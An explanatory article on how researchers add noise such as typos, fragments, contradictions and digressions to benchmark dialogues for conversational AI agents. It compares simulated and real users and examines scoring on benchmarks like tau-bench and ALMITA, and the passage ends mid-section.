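# Injected noise in benchmark dialogues: testing language models on messy conversation

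## What is injected noise, and what is it meant to test?

Injected noise is messiness that researchers deliberately add to the conversations they use to test conversational AI, such as slips, half-finished messages, vague or contradictory requests, and irrelevant remarks. The systems under test are language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many now work as agents, meaning they can use tools, such as a booking system or an order database, as well as reply. A company that wants an agent to handle cancellations needs to estimate beforehand how often it will get them right, and a test in which every customer is clear and patient may give a misleading estimate.

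A benchmark dialogue is a conversation that researchers use to score a model against a known correct outcome. It is clean if the user gives clear and complete information, cooperates and stays on topic. Natural noise is the messiness that real people produce unprompted. Injected noise in the narrow sense covers only what the user does, but some researchers use the word "noise" more broadly. *Sources of Noise in Dialogue and How to Deal with Them* (Chen and Yu, 2022) counts wrong labels in training data as noise, alongside the typos and ambiguous requests of people using the finished system. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also breaks the agent's tools, so that a search fails or returns half a record.

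### Transcripts and simulated users

The older form of benchmark dialogue is a fixed transcript, with every user turn written before the test starts. The tester shows the model the conversation up to some point and compares its next move with a recorded answer. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) contains 10,438 such conversations between a tourist and a clerk at an information centre, about hotels, restaurants, trains and taxis. People played both roles. The tourist worked from a task sheet (a four-star hotel in the centre, three people, five nights from Monday), and the clerk searched a database through a form. This arrangement is called Wizard of Oz because a person plays the machine.

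MultiWOZ has some noise of its own. Some task sheets included a request for a restaurant that did not exist, along with a fallback, so the data contains mild changes of mind. But the team also searched for very short messages and corrected or deleted them, which removed some of the noise that later researchers would put back.

Language models can write the transcripts too. Arcadinho, Aparício and Almeida (2024), in *Automated test generation to evaluate tool-augmented LLMs as conversational AI agents*, generated 192 customer-support conversations and cut each one at every customer message and tool result, which gave 1,420 tests. Any transcript is limited because the user in it cannot react. If the model being tested asks a sensible question that the script does not cover, it gets no answer.

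A user simulator, a language model that plays the customer and answers the agent turn by turn, removes that limit. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this type, with 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The simulator receives a hidden instruction describing who the customer is and what they want. The agent receives tools and a written policy. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final state of the database with the one correct state and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task called for. The wording can differ on every run because the program checks only the outcome.

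This scoring works only if each instruction leads to a single correct end state. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote and reran their instructions until they could find no ambiguity, with at least 40 trials for every shop task. The simulated customers are clear partly because machine grading requires it. Even so, a Princeton page on the benchmark, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known faults, such as wrong answer keys.

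τ-bench has had two successors. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) gave tools to the simulated user as well as the agent, and Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, corrected many of the old tasks and added voice calls. Researchers who study noise tend to start from one of these test beds rather than build their own. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) used both MultiWOZ and τ-bench, turning 89 of the MultiWOZ booking tasks into live ones with a database to check.

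### One cancellation, six ways

In this example, a customer has two orders that have not yet shipped, 1001 (a lamp) and 1002 (a kettle), and wants to cancel the lamp. The orders are invented, but the rules come from τ-bench's shop policy. The agent must first verify the customer's identity, which it has already done in every version below. It may cancel an order only if the order's status is "pending", and it needs the order number and one of two reasons ("no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake"). Before cancelling, it must describe the action and get an explicit yes.

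| Version | The customer writes | Correct next step | Correct final database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | "Please cancel order 1001, the lamp. I no longer need it." | Check the status, ask for a yes, cancel | Lamp cancelled, kettle untouched |
| Self-correction | "Please cancel order 1002, sorry, 1001, the lamp. I no longer need it." | Same as clean | Same as clean |
| Unfinished message | "Please cancel order 10" | Ask for the rest | Same, once the customer completes the request |
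| Missing detail | "Please cancel my order. I no longer need it." | Ask which order | Same if the customer has an answer, otherwise undefined |
| Contradiction | "Please cancel 1001, I no longer need the lamp. And send the lamp to my new address." | Ask which the customer wants | Same if the customer settles on cancelling, otherwise undefined |
| Digression | "Please cancel order 1001, the lamp. I no longer need it, we're moving to Lisbon. Have you been?" | Same as clean | Same as clean |

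The self-correction is a disfluency, a term that covers fillers, repetitions, false starts and repairs. "Sorry" marks the second number as a replacement for the first. An agent that misses this and acts on the first number cancels the kettle, and it cannot reinstate a cancelled order under the policy. In the contradiction, the customer asks the agent to cancel the lamp and also to send it to a new address, without signalling that one request replaces the other. The agent cannot do both and has no grounds for choosing between them.

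A request is underspecified if it lacks a detail needed to carry it out, and whether it does depends on the database as much as on the wording. If the customer had only one pending order, "cancel my order" would be complete enough, because the agent could look the order up and ask for confirmation. With two pending orders, the agent has to ask which one to cancel. The scoring can miss a failure to ask, because an agent that picks an order at random will end in the correct state about half the time if the customer says yes without reading closely. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their check can pass an agent that acted without the customer's confirmation. Wang and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a task succeeds only if the final state is correct and every step leading to it was valid.

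The correct outcome is undefined when nothing behind the user's message determines it. Yao and colleagues ran into this problem with payment methods. If the instruction didn't say which card the customer preferred, the simulator could answer differently on different runs, so there was no single correct database to compare against. Noise is solvable if it leaves the correct outcome unchanged and reachable. Builders take some trouble to keep their noise solvable, since otherwise a failure might be due to the test rather than the model.

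The digression doesn't change the database, but researchers disagree about how an agent should reply to it. Shim and colleagues' simulated customers complain if the agent ignores their small talk. In Arcadinho and colleagues' transcripts, the expected answer to an off-procedure message is that the agent is only there to help with the original issue. Both kinds of reply would pass a check of the final database, but one of them might fail a comparison with a recorded answer.

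### Clumsy customers and hostile ones

Noise differs from an attack in that none of the customers in the table is trying to make the agent do something it shouldn't. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. A customer who forgets an order number has no such goal. If a customer tries to trick the agent into cancelling a neighbour's order, however, the correct outcome is a refusal and an unchanged database. Rudeness alone doesn't make a customer an attacker. The impatient customers in the work of Shim and colleagues threaten and insult the agent, but they still want their train booked, and the agent should still book it.

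Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, exclude attacks from their measurements and test natural variation, such as a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Other builders count both as noise. Arcadinho and colleagues, for example, insert extra customer messages at random points, some of them attacks and others merely outside the procedure. A single score on such a test can't show whether an agent is easily confused by ordinary messages or easily fooled by attacks. "Boundary probing", one of the user behaviours in AgentNoiseBench, is hard to classify because the user deliberately tests the limits of what the agent knows, possibly just out of curiosity.

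### How to express the loss

The success rate is the share of tasks that end in the correct outcome. The absolute drop is the clean success rate minus the noisy one, in percentage points. The relative drop divides that difference by the clean rate:

relative drop = (clean − noisy) / clean

Absolute and relative drops in success rate can give quite different impressions. Wang and colleagues ran 24 models on tasks from τ²-bench with and without user noise. With noise, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model tested with its reasoning mode on, fell from 0.81 to 0.72, and DeepSeek-V3-0324, an older Chinese model, fell from 0.47 to 0.37. (Developers have since superseded both.) The absolute drops are almost equal, at 9 and 10 points, but the relative drops are 11% (0.09/0.81) and 21% (0.10/0.47). The absolute drop is more useful to a shop counting botched orders, since noise would cause 90 extra failures per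 1,000 customers with one model and 100 with the other. The relative drop is more useful to someone who wants to know how much of a model's ability remains under noise. It needs some caution when the success rate without noise is low, because a few lost tasks then make a large percentage.

Rabanser and colleagues report the same information as the noisy rate divided by the clean rate, which would be 0.89 and 0.79 for these two models. They cap the ratio at 1, so a model that did better under noise would look unaffected.

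### The argument for adding noise

Shim and colleagues complain that existing simulators are "agent-friendly", and Wang and colleagues that most benchmarks rest on idealised assumptions. Spelled out, the argument they share runs roughly like this:

1. Real users are messy.
2. Clean benchmark dialogues leave the mess out.
3. Models that do well on clean dialogues may fail on messy ones.
4. So a clean score misleads anyone who reads it as a forecast of results with real users.

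Test builders need records of real conversations to know how often users are messy and in what ways. Shim and colleagues found their very brief and prematurely sent messages in two public collections of chats with language models, LMSYS and WildChat. For impatience and small talk, they relied largely on marketing research about difficult customers, which is evidence of how people treat staff and only indirectly of how they treat software. Chen and Yu found noise in about 10% of the dialogues they sampled from ten published datasets. That count includes labelling errors, and the datasets were curated, so it is a poor guide to what customers type into a shop's chat window.

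Testing the claim that clean tests leave out the messiness of real conversation requires comparing real and simulated users on the same tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made that comparison with 451 people and describe the simulated version as an "easy mode".

Showing that models fail on messy dialogues requires running the same model on the same tasks several times with and without noise, keeping everything else the same. The runs have to be repeated because an agent's results vary even when nothing changes. In June 2024 GPT-4o, then the strongest model on τ-bench, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving the same task eight times out of eight was below 25%. One clean run and one noisy run could therefore differ by several points through luck alone, so Shim and colleagues average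 over four trials per task.

The step to the conclusion is the hardest to support. Even if the first three claims are true, a noisy score may not predict results with real people any better than a clean one, because the injected noise may be the wrong kind or there may be too much of it. Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts such results, and measuring it here requires comparing both scores with results from real users of the same models. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users were too pessimistic on some tasks and too optimistic on others.

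"Misleads" is also ambiguous. Clean scores might overstate how well every model will do and still rank the models correctly, which would be good enough for a company choosing between them. The AgentNoiseBench results are weak evidence that noise can change the ranking. With reasoning on, Claude 4.5 Sonnet beat o3 on the clean τ²-bench tasks, 0.73 to 0.70, but lost to it under user noise, 0.65 to 0.68. These gaps are small, and the scores vary by about two points from run to run.

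### Typical users or weak points

Researchers inject noise either to imitate typical users, so that the score reflects how the agent will perform in real use, or to find behaviour that breaks the agent, however rare. These purposes call for different noise. In *Persona Generators*, a Google DeepMind paper on generating populations of simulated people, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) call the first "density matching" and the second "support coverage". They argue that density matching is unsuited to stress-testing because rare users with extreme behaviour cause many of the critical failures.

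If one customer in 200 sends a contradictory request, a test of 115 dialogues that matched this rate would more likely than not include no such customer. A shop with a million conversations a year would get 5,000 of them. To learn how the agent handles contradictions, the test's builder has to include them far more often than they occur in real conversations.

A score from tests with injected noise can't by itself predict a model's success rate in real use, which also depends on how often real conversations are that noisy. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 0.81 to 0.72 in tests with user noise. If one real conversation in ten were that noisy (an assumed figure) and the rest were clean, the expected success rate would be 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.72, or about 0.80, one percentage point below the clean score.

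AgentNoiseBench both imitates real interactions and searches for weak points. Wang and colleagues drew their types of noise from logs of real interactions, then tuned the instructions of the noise-writing model to hurt a strong reference agent as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. The performance drops they report are best read as close to the most harm that realistic types of noise can do.

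Paglieri and colleagues think the two aims can be reconciled, because once a simulated population covers the full range of people, a researcher can re-sample it to match any real mix. Their populations, built for range, matched human trait distributions better than some built to match human statistics, although the evidence comes from questionnaire answers, not conversations with an agent. Re-sampling also requires knowing the real mix, which for contradictory cancellations would mean counting them in a shop's logs.

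## How do synthetic conversations differ from real ones?

Companies keep most of their chat logs private, so outside researchers can't directly count how often a shop's customers send fragments or change their minds. Zhou and colleagues provide the closest substitute by comparing real and simulated customers on τ-bench. Public chat collections allow a looser comparison, since the people in them had needs of their own but mostly weren't customers.

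### People and simulators on the same tasks

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 participants in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read a τ-bench instruction beside a chat window and played the customer it described. Three groups worked through the same 165 shop and airline tasks, which produced 495 conversations. The team then had 31 language models play the customer on those tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation, so any systematic difference between the human and model conversations must come from the customer.

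The comparison covers four dimensions of behaviour:

- Communication style is mainly the length, politeness and variety of the customer's turns.
- Information pattern is how much the customer reveals per turn, and how early.
- Clarification covers signs of doubt or certainty, and questions put back to the agent.
- Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

A program measured all of these by counting words and matching patterns. The figures below are for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that many benchmarks have used as a simulator.

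| Share of customer turns that | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| contain a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| express uncertainty ("maybe", "not sure") | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| change approach ("instead", "on second thought") | 19.1% | 8.4% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, plus the order number if available, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, in the same role, gave the same details in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

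Simulators also tend to volunteer details early. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used 43% of its words in its first two turns, compared with 32% for people. Some of that gap may simply be due to shorter conversations, in which the first two turns make up a larger share of the words.

People blamed the agent more readily than simulators did. One participant wrote "This is ridiculous" about a fee, whereas simulators usually redirected the agent politely. The counts for this dimension are the least reliable, however, because the program searched every turn for words like "instead", whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe a more direct test in *ConvApparel*. Google researchers randomly assigned each shopper to a helpful agent or a deliberately bad one, and collected over 4,000 conversations about buying clothes. A simulator given only written instructions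 stayed polite and patient with the bad agent. Two others, which drew on real conversations with the good agent, became noticeably more frustrated with the bad one, as people did. Excessive patience in simulated customers is therefore avoidable.

### Scoring the resemblance

Zhou and colleagues score each measure with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, which compares the model's value M with the human value H:

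Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

The coefficient is 100 when the two values are identical. For GPT-4o's short turns it is 100 × 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0), or 6.7. For its polite turns it is 47.6, despite a larger gap in percentage points, because the coefficient depends on the ratio between the two values. Small gaps in rare behaviour can therefore lower the score sharply. A simulator that never does something people do in 1% of turns scores 0 on that measure.

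The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores out of 100. Four cover the behavioural dimensions, and each is the mean of that dimension's Dice values. The fifth measures how closely the agent's success with the simulator matches its success with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

The best simulator, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People compared with other people scored 92.7. The shortfall was largest in communication style, where no simulator got above 60.8 and people scored 87.4. Choosing a stronger model was not a dependable remedy. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro only 61.7, though OpenAI's models did tend to improve with capability. (Google has since superseded both Gemini models.)

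### The effect on the agent's success rate

The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks when the customers were people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. If we treat that simulator as the clean condition and people as the noisy one, the relative drop is 18%.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulators' cooperativeness. This is plausible, but part of the 14-point gap may come from people playing the role imperfectly, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. A participant who misreads the instruction, or agrees to something it rules out, will leave the database in the wrong state even if the agent did everything it was asked. In 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check, the participant thought the agent had succeeded, though some of those participants will have been wrong and some of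 the tasks have faulty answer keys.

The team used GPT-5 to screen for poor role-playing and discarded the conversations it rejected. That should have removed some of these errors. It may also have removed customers who were careless in a realistic way, since in a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a human reviewer had accepted.

Four of the 31 simulators were specialised models that their developers had trained to imitate users or to sound human. With all four, the agent's success rate fell below the human figure. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability to follow complicated role-play instructions rather than to greater realism, and point to the models' User-Sim scores, which run from 46.9 to 67.2. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. An agent can hardly complete a task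 that the customer never conveys, so a low success rate does not by itself show that a simulator is realistic.

The human figures have limits too. Participants were paid to play customers and had no money or holiday at stake, which may have made them more patient than real customers, or less careful. Nearly nine in ten spoke English as their main language. The study covers two service domains, with three human conversations per task. Zhou and colleagues reran five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and got much the same ranking, but no human participants talked to that agent, so the 63.6% figure applies only to GPT-5.2.

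### Why assistants make tidy customers

Most simulators are ordinary assistants instructed to act as a customer. Developers make an assistant by further training a base model, which has learned to continue text of all kinds, to give complete, well-organised and unambiguous answers. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* that this further training makes assistants bad at simulating users, because real users put in little effort and reveal what they want bit by bit.

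In one study, researchers instructed several AI assistants to play the user, spread information across turns, keep messages short and make the occasional typo. An AI-text detector rated real users' opening messages 90% likely to be human-written on average, compared with 3% for GPT-4o's. In another test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. A real user who knew the answer wouldn't have asked, but GPT-4o tried to answer about 61% of the time.

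Assistant models playing users also tend to continue conversations that real users would end. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked nine models to predict what a real user would write after the chatbot's first reply, or to indicate that the user would write nothing. The models continued the conversation between 87% and 99% of the time, but about 59% of conversations in WildChat, the source dataset, end after a single exchange. People given the same task predicted the endings better but were no better than the models at matching the wording and style of the real next message. A poor match with one particular user is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is unrealistic, and patterns across many conversations are more informative.

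Naous and colleagues instead propose a user language model, trained to write the user's side of a conversation. They trained models on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to predict each user message from a short summary of the user's goal and the conversation so far. The larger of their two models, UserLM-8b, scored 80% on the detector and kept to the user's role 94% of the time. Training worked better when it started from a base model rather than an assistant, and larger assistants were not consistently better simulators than smaller ones. Both results fit the claim that assistant training causes the tidiness.

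Naous and colleagues tested GPT-4o as an assistant to simulated users on 65 maths and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They present the lower score as more realistic, but messier wording is only one possible reason for the drop. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the information in the task, against about 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added its own demands, such as naming a function "rabbit". Some of the tasks the assistant failed may have become unsolvable or turned into different tasks.

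UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, against 71.2 for GPT-4o, but it did better in a different setting. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and had seven simulators pursue the same goals. UserLM-8b came closest to the real users on five of seven measures. Those goals fit in a sentence, like the ones in its training, whereas a τ-bench customer has to keep track of names, order numbers and conditions. The test also favoured UserLM-8b because it was trained on WildChat.

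### What chat logs show

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected a million conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M is about as large and comes from websites where visitors could try different models. Neither is a neutral sample of everyday use. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that 39% of the conversations in a later, larger release of WildChat begin with text from widely shared templates, such as one for writing image prompts. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS chats as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models.

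The logs show that people write much less than simulators. In Liu and colleagues' sample, real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, spread over seven turns. GPT-5.2, told only that it was a human user, wrote 659 words over five turns. When the instruction also described a suitable person, such as someone newly diagnosed with diabetes, it wrote 2,102 words.

Averages can exaggerate how long a typical message is, because a few people paste in whole documents. The mean user message in WildChat is 296 tokens (word fragments), with a standard deviation of 1,609. In a filtered set of WildChat prompts that *PromptPrint* (2026) analyses, the mean is 187 characters and the median is 98. A benchmark builder who matched the average length in WildChat would therefore create simulated users far wordier than most WildChat users. Length also depends on the service. *EduWild* (2026), a study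 of chatbots that teachers set up, reports user messages of 5 to 9 words, depending on the group of users.

Typing errors may be easier to imitate than brevity. Liu and colleagues ran a grammar checker over their conversations and found an error rate of 9.17 for real users, 2.06 for GPT-4o-mini, and 9.91 for GPT-5.2 with the plain instruction. Both models had been told that people make typos, but not to overdo them. GPT-5.2 came close to the real users' error rate while writing more than four times as many words. The rate doesn't distinguish between kinds of error, though, and Meshi and Goldman report that even their best simulators, which they had trained on real conversations, could still be identified by their flawless grammar.

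Transcripts of people talking to human staff would be a misleading guide to these errors. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that messages to human agents were 14.5% more polite and 5.3% more grammatical than messages to language models.

People also tend to spread a real request over several turns. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) measured what share of a user's distinct words in a conversation appears in each turn. No single turn contained more than half of them in 30% of conversations from a commercial service and 49% of those in PRISM, a research collection. In commercial conversations with at least five user turns, the first turn typically contained about a quarter. These figures overstate how gradually people explain a single task, because some of the later words belong to new subjects rather than to the first request.

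Estimates of how often people change the subject vary widely. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort WildChat messages and classed 40% as new requests made after the first one, a category that includes substantial rewordings of the original request. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, classed only 12.5% of user messages as completely new requests and 57% as extensions of the current task. They paid people to bring two tasks of their own and let them start a new conversation at any time, which probably kept different subjects in separate conversations.

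Neither figure measures how often people digress. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a poem and then for tax advice has started a new task, whereas a customer who mentions a move to Lisbon while cancelling a lamp order has digressed but still wants the order cancelled. Liu and colleagues' sample can't provide a rate of digression either, because they removed irrelevant turns from the conversations before comparing them.

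## How is noise written into scripted dialogues?

The simplest way to make a scripted dialogue more like real chat logs is to edit the user's messages one at a time. Later researchers added whole exchanges to a script, or planned the noise before creating the dialogue. The method limits which failures a test can reveal. A misspelled word tests whether a model can still read the message, and an unrelated question halfway through a cancellation tests whether it can keep track of the task.

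### Editing single messages

Older dialogue systems use an intent classifier to decide what the user wants (to book a flight, say) and a slot labeller to pick out the details (the city or the date). Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, tested both parts on noisy versions of two public collections, ATIS (questions about flights) and SNIPS (commands to a voice assistant). They worked at Amazon and chose seven kinds of noise common in the traffic of a commercial dialogue service.

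| Noise type | "book a flight from San Jose to NYC" becomes | Who or what made the test version |
|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation | "... San Jose 2 NYC" | Trained staff |
| Capitals | "BOOK A FLIGHT ..." | A rule |
| Misspelling | "book a flite ..." | A program using a list of real misspellings |
| Changed word form | "start booking a flight ..." | Trained staff |
| Paraphrase | "can you book me a flight ..." | Trained staff |
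| Punctuation | The same words with a full stop | Trained staff |
| Synonym | "reserve a flight ..." | Trained staff |

The staff could change only the words around details such as "San Jose", so the answer key still applied. They left out any sentence they couldn't alter believably. The team compared each noisy set with clean versions of the same sentences.

The tested system was built on BERT, a Google language model from 2018. On average, noise lowered its accuracy on intents by 13.5 points and its score for details by 18.9 points, but the damage was uneven. On SNIPS, capital letters cut intent accuracy from about 98% to 23%, while no other type of noise lowered it by as much as one point. BERT's vocabulary lacked most fully capitalised words, so the system broke them into fragments it had not learned to interpret. After the team put half of the training words in capitals, accuracy on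 the capitalised test returned to 98.7%.

On ATIS, replacing words with synonyms lowered the system's score by nearly 20 points, partly because the system had learned to link single words to intents. If a user wrote "planes" instead of "flights", it classified the request as a question about types of aircraft. These failures come from the vocabulary and narrow training data of one kind of system, so they are weak evidence of how a model from 2026 would handle the same sentences.

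### Adding whole exchanges

When a customer asks the agent to repeat itself, the dialogue gains at least two turns, so editing single messages can't reproduce this. In *Evaluating Robustness of Dialogue Summarization Models*, Gupta, Gunasekara and colleagues (2023) changed both single messages and the sequence of turns, and measured how the changes affected automatic conversation summaries.

Their utterance-level changes resemble the older ones. A program replaced letters with neighbours on the keyboard, dropped words like "the", swapped "their" for "there" and scattered fillers such as "uhm". It put no typing errors in proper names, so restaurants kept their names. The dialogue-level changes mostly added turns that carried no new information. One speaker asked the other to repeat something and got a paraphrase of the earlier message, or the agent asked the customer to wait and later thanked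 them for waiting. The program also added greetings and closing remarks, split long messages every five words, and joined consecutive messages from the same speaker.

This approach assumes that the altered conversation keeps its meaning. To check, the team made 480 altered versions of 60 conversations. Two people judged whether the original human-written summary still fitted each version, and a third broke ties. They accepted 97.5% of the versions.

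The noise affected the models more than it did the judges. Models tended to include an unimportant message in the summary if it appeared twice, apparently because they used repetition as a sign of importance. They also gave more weight to whatever came first, so adding a greeting was surprisingly disruptive.

The team used customer-support conversations from Twitter to measure how much adding noise to a conversation changed its summary. For three models trained on these conversations, utterance-level and dialogue-level noise each changed the summaries by about 17%. Two models trained to follow instructions, as today's assistants are, were less stable. For one of them, FLAN-T5, the summaries changed by 38% under utterance-level noise and 44% under dialogue-level noise.

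Instruction training may not be the cause, because these two models, unlike the other three, had not been trained on the Twitter collection. A changed summary also isn't necessarily worse. When Gupta and colleagues instead measured how much the similarity to the human-written summary changed, FLAN-T5 was about equally sensitive to both levels, at 41% and 40%.

### Planning the noise before the dialogue

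Both of these studies added noise to existing conversations. Arcadinho and colleagues at Zendesk, a customer-service software company, instead put the noise into a plan and wrote the dialogue afterwards. They created the 192 conversations in their benchmark, ALMITA, in the following steps.

1. GPT-4, which did the writing at every stage, listed 84 customer problems and drafted two procedures for each. The procedure for a missing order might let the customer cancel it or get a refund, provided they give a valid order number.
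2. GPT-4 then worked out which tools the agent would need, such as one that looks up an order.
3. It turned the procedure into a flowgraph, a diagram of the agent's side of the conversation. Each node is something the agent does, and each link is a customer reply or tool result that leads to the next action.
4. It converted the flowgraph into a conversation graph, which has nodes for the customer's messages as well, so that a route through it reads like a dialogue.
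5. A noise generator went through the agent's nodes and, with a set probability such as 20%, attached an extra customer message and a set reply to it.
6. A path sampler chose routes through the graph.
7. GPT-4 wrote each route out as a full conversation.
8. A program cut each conversation into tests of the agent's next move.

A language model wrote the extra messages in advance. Attacks and off-procedure remarks all get the same set reply, a reminder that the agent is there for the original issue. Flow AI's blog post *Automating Test Set Creation for Conversational AI Agents* describes a customer who asks about billing while the agent is troubleshooting their router. The correct reply steers them back to the router, although many real companies would want the agent to help with the bill too.

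The graphs are mainly meant to stop GPT-4 from inventing steps and to make the tests cover every branch of a procedure. Two reviewers discarded anything that either of them thought wrong, and only 14 of the 84 problems made it into the final set. They accepted 88% of the conversations written from graphs, compared with 68% of 50 conversations that GPT-4 wrote directly from procedures. Some graphs had already failed inspection by then, so Arcadinho and colleagues put the comparable figure for the graph method at 78%. With only 50 conversations in the comparison sample, that ten-point advantage could be partly luck.

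### How often a conversation meets noise

A 20% setting doesn't mean that 20% of conversations contain noise. Consider a route on which the agent speaks six times before its closing message, and suppose that each of those six nodes has one ordinary next step. Each node has a 0.2 chance of receiving a detour. If it has one, the sampler faces two options. On its first walk it has visited neither, so it chooses each with probability 0.5. The chance of entering a detour at any one node is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the chance of meeting at least one along the route is:

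1 − (1 − 0.1)⁶ = 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

So about 47% of first walks would include noise. The figure changes on later walks because the sampler chooses each option with a probability inversely proportional to one plus the number of earlier visits to it. If the first walk skipped a detour, the next walk to reach that node takes the detour with probability 2/3. But the noise generator places detours only once per graph, and about a quarter of six-node routes (0.8⁶, or 26%) would have none, no matter how often the sampler walked them. Arcadinho and colleagues don't report the actual share of noisy conversations.

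Arcadinho and colleagues also don't make clear whether the customer returns to the original problem after a detour. Their noise generator links the agent's node to the extra message, and that message to the set reply. They describe no link from the set reply back to the procedure, and the sampler stops when it reaches a node with nothing after it. If the generator works exactly as described, a conversation that enters a detour would end with the agent's refusal, before the missing order is resolved.

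The shortest routes in ALMITA have only three nodes. These could be an opening message, a detour and a fixed reply, but they could also be very short ordinary routes. If detours do end conversations, the benchmark tests whether an agent refuses to follow a detour but not whether it can then return to the original task.

### GPT-4o's score of 14.1%

The May 2024 version of GPT-4o passed 88.9% of ALMITA's individual tests but only 14.1% of whole conversations. A model passes a conversation only if it passes every test in it. The other models, all from 2023 or 2024 and since superseded, did worse on whole conversations. Claude 3 Sonnet passed 10.4% and GPT-4 passed 4.2%.

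Much of the drop is expected, because a model has more chances to fail in a longer conversation. ALMITA has 1,420 tests in 192 conversations, or about 7.4 per conversation. If GPT-4o's errors were independent, it would get about 0.889^7.4, or 42%, of conversations entirely right, which is about three times the reported 14.1%.

The results don't show whether noise caused the rest of the drop. The scores cover all 192 conversations, with and without noise, and Arcadinho and colleagues don't report separate results for the two groups. They also have no clean version of the noisy conversations to compare with. In *Building realistic multi‑turn tests for AI agents*, a post on Zendesk's website, Almeida (2025), a co-author of the benchmark, still lists the conversation scores under the heading of noisy dialogues and links the drop to multiple steps, clarifications and interruptions.

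The two scores are inconsistent with each other. If 14.1% of the 192 conversations were correct, the other 165 must each contain at least one failed test, but a pass rate of 88.9% on 1,420 tests leaves only about 158 failures.

A possible explanation is that the single-test score gives credit for replies that differ from the recorded wording. When the correct move was a reply, GPT-4o replied 92.7% of the time, and 75.2% of those replies were close enough to the recorded wording, which makes about 70% overall. The corresponding figure for tool calls is 89%. A score that counted wording should fall between the two, depending on the mix of tests, and 88.9% is at the very top of that range. With an equal mix, the score would be about 79%. If errors were independent, about 18% of conversations would then be fully correct, not far from the observed 14.1%. If this explanation is right, most of the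 shortfall comes from replies that differ from the script, and noise need not have contributed.

The reply check is crude. A program scores how similar the two texts are, and Arcadinho and colleagues chose the passing score after looking at some examples. They acknowledge that it may be too strict, since different replies can be acceptable at the same point in a conversation.

### Clean and noisy versions of the same conversation

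Unlike ALMITA, *DiagFlowBench* (2026), which tests models on diagnostic procedures, has matched versions of each conversation with and without off-procedure messages. It was also built from graphs. Nearly every route has two cooperative conversations, one plain and one with some noise of its own, and each has a copy with off-procedure messages added. Each copy has between one and seven of these messages, with an average of two. They never come at the end, so the conversation always continues after them.

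A language model acting as a verifier then checked each added message to see whether it was really off-procedure. For example, if the agent has asked whether a warning light is on, a rambling complaint that mentions the light may answer the question. The correct next step would then be to continue the procedure, and a model that did so would be unfairly marked wrong. The verifier rejected 437 of 2,110 planned messages, about one in five. After further filtering, 838 of the original 1,013 pairs remained.

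That rejection rate suggests a weakness in ALMITA's method, which attaches ready-made messages to nodes chosen at random. ALMITA's human reviewers may have caught the messages that didn't fit. The fully automatic version, auto-ALMITA, had no such review, but the models ranked in the same order by single-test score on both versions.

### Writing the repair as well as the error

ALMITA's set reply dismisses the customer, whereas people in ordinary conversation usually respond to a misunderstanding by clearing it up, which linguists call repair. In *CoPrUS*, Steindl, Schäfer and Ludwig (2024) wrote both the misunderstanding and its repair into MultiWOZ, the collection of tourist-information dialogues. They found the original dialogues "sterile", with almost no miscommunication, and suspected that the paid participants had been on their best behaviour.

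In their version, the user fails to understand the system. The examples below apply their three error types to the lamp order.

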